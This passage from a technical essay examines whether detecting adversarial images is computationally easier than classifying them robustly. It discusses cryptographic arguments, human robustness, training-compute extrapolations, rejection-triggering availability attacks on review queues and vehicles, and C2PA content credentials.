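The evidence about classifiers is weaker still, since the best known classifier is not the best possible one. TRADES, a robust training method from 2019, produced a network that Croce and colleagues measured at 53.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. A detector with 70% robust accuracy at 16/255 would have looked impressive next to that result, but it would look ordinary next to the 75.28% that Amini and colleagues reached in 2024. Classifiers may also be limited by training data rather than computing time, in which case the gap would not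 be computational.

The failure of purifiers also does not show that the search in Theorem 4 is hard. When the energy-based purifier drops to 6%, its steps may have failed to find a low-energy image of the right class, or they may have found a low-energy image of the wrong class. Only the first would suggest that the search is hard. If low-energy images of the wrong class are within reach of the search, the energy network is a poor detector, and exhaustive search would not fix that. Telling these cases apart would first require a detector known to be robust at 16/255.

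A certified detector with a low enough DetRisk would settle the detection side of the comparison, but no experiment on a single collection of images can settle the classification side. There are only finitely many possible CIFAR-10 images, so a fixed but enormous table could list the best label for each, and looking up a label would take constant time in the theoretical sense. Showing that classification takes more than polynomial time requires a family of tasks with increasingly long inputs and an argument that covers every polynomial-time classifier, including those nobody has built.

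## What a gap would mean for systems that reject inputs

Experiments cannot settle whether photographs have a computational gap like that of the random codes, but cryptography offers an indirect argument that they do not. Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has a robust classifier but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task yields a one-way function. They call this a win-win result because either engineers can train a robust classifier efficiently or cryptographers gain a new source of one-way functions.

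### Would photographs yield cryptography?

The formal result considers two equally common classes and an attack P that runs in polynomial time and stays within the radius. It makes two assumptions:

- Some classifier, however slow, stays correct under any change within the radius on at least 90% of the clean inputs in each class.
- Every efficiently learned classifier labels at most 60% of the inputs altered by P correctly.

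Now apply P to random inputs from both classes. The slow classifier outputs 1 on at least 90% of the altered class 1 inputs and at most 10% of the altered class 0 inputs, so the two altered distributions are very different. But an efficient test that output 1 on one of them more than 20 percentage points more often than on the other would be a classifier with over 60% accuracy, which the second assumption rules out. A standard theorem builds a one-way function from any two such distributions, provided that a program can generate both efficiently. (The task with the unpredictable function h needed no cryptographic assumption because its inputs are slow to generate.)

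The proof does not depend on how fast the robust classifier runs, so it also applies when comparing detection with classification. If a detector has a robust risk of at most 10% on each class at radius ε, Theorem 4 converts it into a slow classifier that meets the first assumption at ε/2. If, in addition, a single fast attack at ε/2 defeats every fast classifier, then one-way functions exist.

Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if one-way functions arose from a natural task such as labelling images. On their optimistic reading, efficient algorithms for finding robust classifiers for natural data exist, but researchers haven't discovered them yet.

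Public-key encryption built this way would be even stranger. You would send a 0 by taking a new photograph of a cat and running the attack on it, and a 1 by doing the same with a dog. Only someone with a robust classifier could read the message, but if people are robust classifiers, any eavesdropper could read it by looking at the picture. Degwekar and colleagues note that the scheme also requires a way to create the task together with its robust classifier, which may be impossible for naturally occurring tasks.

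Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge a large loophole in their argument, because it requires P to be a single attack that works against every efficient classifier. The usual attacks on image classifiers follow the gradients of one particular network, so they don't meet this requirement. If each classifier needs its own attack, a single attack that works against every classifier that runs within a given time limit may take longer to run than those classifiers do. Such an attack would not give a one-way function, which must be easier to compute than to invert.

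Photographs could therefore have a gap without yielding any cryptography. With the random codes, random flips defeat every fast classifier, and the attacker doesn't need to study the classifier first. The win-win result makes that kind of gap look unlikely for photographs, but it is little evidence about gaps where the attacker does need to study the classifier. The result also concerns polynomial time, so it allows robust classifiers that are learnable in theory but take far too much computation in practice.

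### Human vision and the cost of training

Tramèr's point that human vision is already a fast, robust classifier is a more direct argument against a gap in labelling time. It seems mostly right, but people are less robust than it suggests. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered by up to 8/255 to fool their best network. They estimate from this small study that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels.

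If nobody can recover those labels, Theorem 4 implies that no detector at 16/255 can have robust accuracy much above 90% either. The attack targeted a network, so an attack aimed at human vision might fool people more often.

Human vision also doesn't show how much computation learning takes. Evolution shaped human vision over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then trains it for years. Even if labelling photographs robustly is fast, finding a program that does it could be very slow.

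Tramèr's evidence that data is the real limit consists of the proof by Schmidt and colleagues and the fact that adversarially trained networks fit their training images perfectly. Both suggest that more data would help, but neither shows how much computation it would take to use that data.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to train a network that matches human robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula that predicts robustness from network size and the number and quality of the images. According to the formula, matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. 25,000 of the graphics processors used to train large AI models would need about 3,000 years to do this. Their best network reached 74% robust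 accuracy with a little over 10²¹ operations.

An extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, and it assumes current training methods. Still, it suggests that computation would become the limit if data stopped being one. Tramèr's evidence concerns existing classifiers and does not rule out a gap in the computation needed for training. Bartoldson and colleagues do not show that such a gap exists, because they did not measure how much computation it takes to train a detector.

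Worst-case theory does not settle the matter either. Marro and Lombardi proved that making a ReLU network robust, even on a single input, is probably harder than attacking it. An attacker needs to find one change that fools the network, while a trainer needs to find parameters that work against every change, and problems of this second form are probably harder than anything in NP. But training a detector is a problem of the same form, so the result gives no reason to think that detectors take less computation to train. Marro and Lombardi also chose their networks to make the proof work and did not examine whether such networks arise from natural data.

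### What an attacker gains from a rejection

If some useful task does have a gap, a system could run a fast detector on every input and avoid wrong answers that no fast classifier could avoid. It might also keep more of its accuracy on clean inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on Bunzel's list labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. A system that added a detector to the ordinary network could stay close to 99.5% if it rarely rejected clean images.

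An attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may still be able to prevent any answer at all. DetRisk does not measure this. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports that CCAT, a detector for handwritten digits, rejects only 1.82% of clean images and has a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02, a twentieth of that radius, can make CCAT reject the image.

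How much damage this does depends on the fallback, which is whatever happens after a rejection. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, distinguish fallbacks that give a worse answer from fallbacks that take more resources or give no answer. If a system rejects a share a of its inputs, the average cost per input with a more expensive fallback is

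c_model + a · c_fallback

They estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input, so when a is only 1%, human review already takes ten times as much total time as the model. The attacker controls a and can make it very large. In one test in *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), tampering with sensor data raised the share of cases that a maintenance system passed to people from about 3% to 96%.

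### Documents that can wait

Consider an office that receives 100,000 scanned forms a day. Its detector rejects 1% of clean forms, and five reviewers check the rejected ones. Each review takes two minutes, so in an eight-hour day the reviewers can handle 1,200 forms. An attacker now sends additional forms, altered so that the detector rejects them:

| Altered forms per day | Forms to review | Added to the backlog each day |
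|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,800 |

The attacker needs to send only just over 200 forms a day, or 0.2% of the traffic, to create a growing backlog. If the attacker sends 1,000 a day, 4,000 forms are waiting after five days, which is more than three days' work for the reviewers. Half of the forms sent for review come from honest people whose forms the detector rejected by mistake.

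The office would at least notice the extra forms. If mistaken rejections are independent, their number should rarely differ from 1,000 by more than 100, so even 200 extra forms would stand out. The office could then limit how many reviews each sender can trigger, although this works only if the attacker can't invent new senders.

An attacker may not even have to submit anything. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the scanner, a short piece of code in a popular software library could send every app that uses the library to review.

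Repeated false alarms can also make people stop trusting the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes altered text that sets off a detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. If moderators keep finding nothing wrong, the company may switch the detector off. Where a system chooses among several experts, an attacker may also influence which one reviews a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) considers an attacker who steers cases to a business partner.

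In all these systems, the reviewer does the job of the slow classifier in Theorem 4. A gap is most useful when the slow classifier can be run on a few inputs but not on all of them. On the random-code task, it needs too much computation to run on even one input, so no reviewer could help. The only remedy in that case is to ask the sender for another copy, as computer networks routinely do when a message fails its error check. This does not help if the attacker can damage every copy.

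### Traffic signs that cannot wait

A car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour covers 30 metres every second. If its camera can first read a sign from 60 metres away, the car has two seconds to react, which is too little time for human review.

The car has to do something after a rejection. It can keep its speed, brake, or ask the driver to take over, and whichever it does becomes a default label that an attacker can trigger. Suppose the car keeps its speed, and 30% of signs require it to slow down or stop. Even with a DetRisk of zero, an attacker who can always force a rejection makes the car do the wrong thing at 30% of signs. Such a system should be measured by its ordinary robust risk, with every rejection replaced by the default label.

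Many applications fall between these extremes. Rejecting a badly damaged input may be fine, while rejecting one with a barely visible change is not. Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is at most αε, for some α between 0 and 1. They count a wrong label as an error for any change up to ε. The resulting risk equals DetRisk when α = 0 and RobRisk when α = 1.

They also generalise the construction in Theorem 5 for tasks with two labels. Starting from a classifier f, their detector rejects every input within δε of f's decision boundary. Its risk is at most RobRisk(f, ε′), where

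ε′ = max(α + δ, 1 − δ) · ε

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If the detector may reject any perturbed input (α = 0), ε′ equals Tramèr's ε/2. If it may not reject changes up to half the radius (α = 1/2), f must be robust at 0.75ε, and the advantage in radius shrinks from a factor of 2 to 1.33.

The computational advantage can shrink much faster. On the random-code task, the detector rejects an input after a single flipped bit. For any fixed α above zero, a program must correctly label inputs in which a constant share of the bits have changed. Under the same LPN assumption as before, no fast program does this better than guessing, so the gap disappears. The detector could still repair a few flips before rejecting. Repairing ten flips in an 8,000-bit input takes about four guesses by Prange's method. Ten repairs would be enough for occasional transmission errors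 but not for a determined attacker.

### Signed photographs

A designer who cannot rely on natural data can try to make clean inputs hard to imitate. For images, the closest practical counterpart to the signature-based detector is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential is a signed record of an image's history, such as when and where someone created it and which tools they used to edit it. Cryptographic hashes tie the record to the image, so a program can reject any image that no longer matches its credential.

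However, C2PA does not prevent an attacker from removing the credential. A system that accepts images without credentials is as vulnerable as before, while one that rejects them also rejects every honest image that lacks a credential. If 20% of honest images had one, the detector's robust risk would be at least 80%. The signature construction avoids this problem because every clean input carries a signature.

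C2PA suggests recovering missing credentials from online repositories using "soft bindings", such as a watermark hidden in the image. But the watermark has to survive the attacker's changes, so recovering it is also a robust recognition problem. Treating unsigned images as suspect has social drawbacks too. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of provenance data alone can lower trust in an image, and Paquin (2025) points out that signing everything threatens the privacy of individuals and of newsrooms that need to protect their sources.

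According to C2PA (2025), a valid credential shows that the provenance record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It does not show that the record is true.

A valid signature doesn't show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine either, because it protects the image only after the camera has taken it. If someone puts an adversarial sticker on a traffic sign, a camera that hasn't been tampered with will photograph the sticker and sign the image. A classifier can also mislabel a genuine photograph.

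Editing causes another difficulty, because cropping or compressing an image changes the file. An editing program can issue a new credential, but the system then has to trust that program too. If the program signs whatever its user produces, an attacker can use it to sign an adversarial example.

Signatures are more useful where one organisation controls every source, such as a factory that gives each of its sensors a key. The factory can reject all unsigned readings without losing legitimate ones, but if someone heats a sensor with a lamp, the false reading will still have a valid signature. If the source already knows the label, it is simpler to sign the label itself. For example, a company that issues electronic invoices can sign the amount due as a number, so the recipient doesn't need a classifier to read it.
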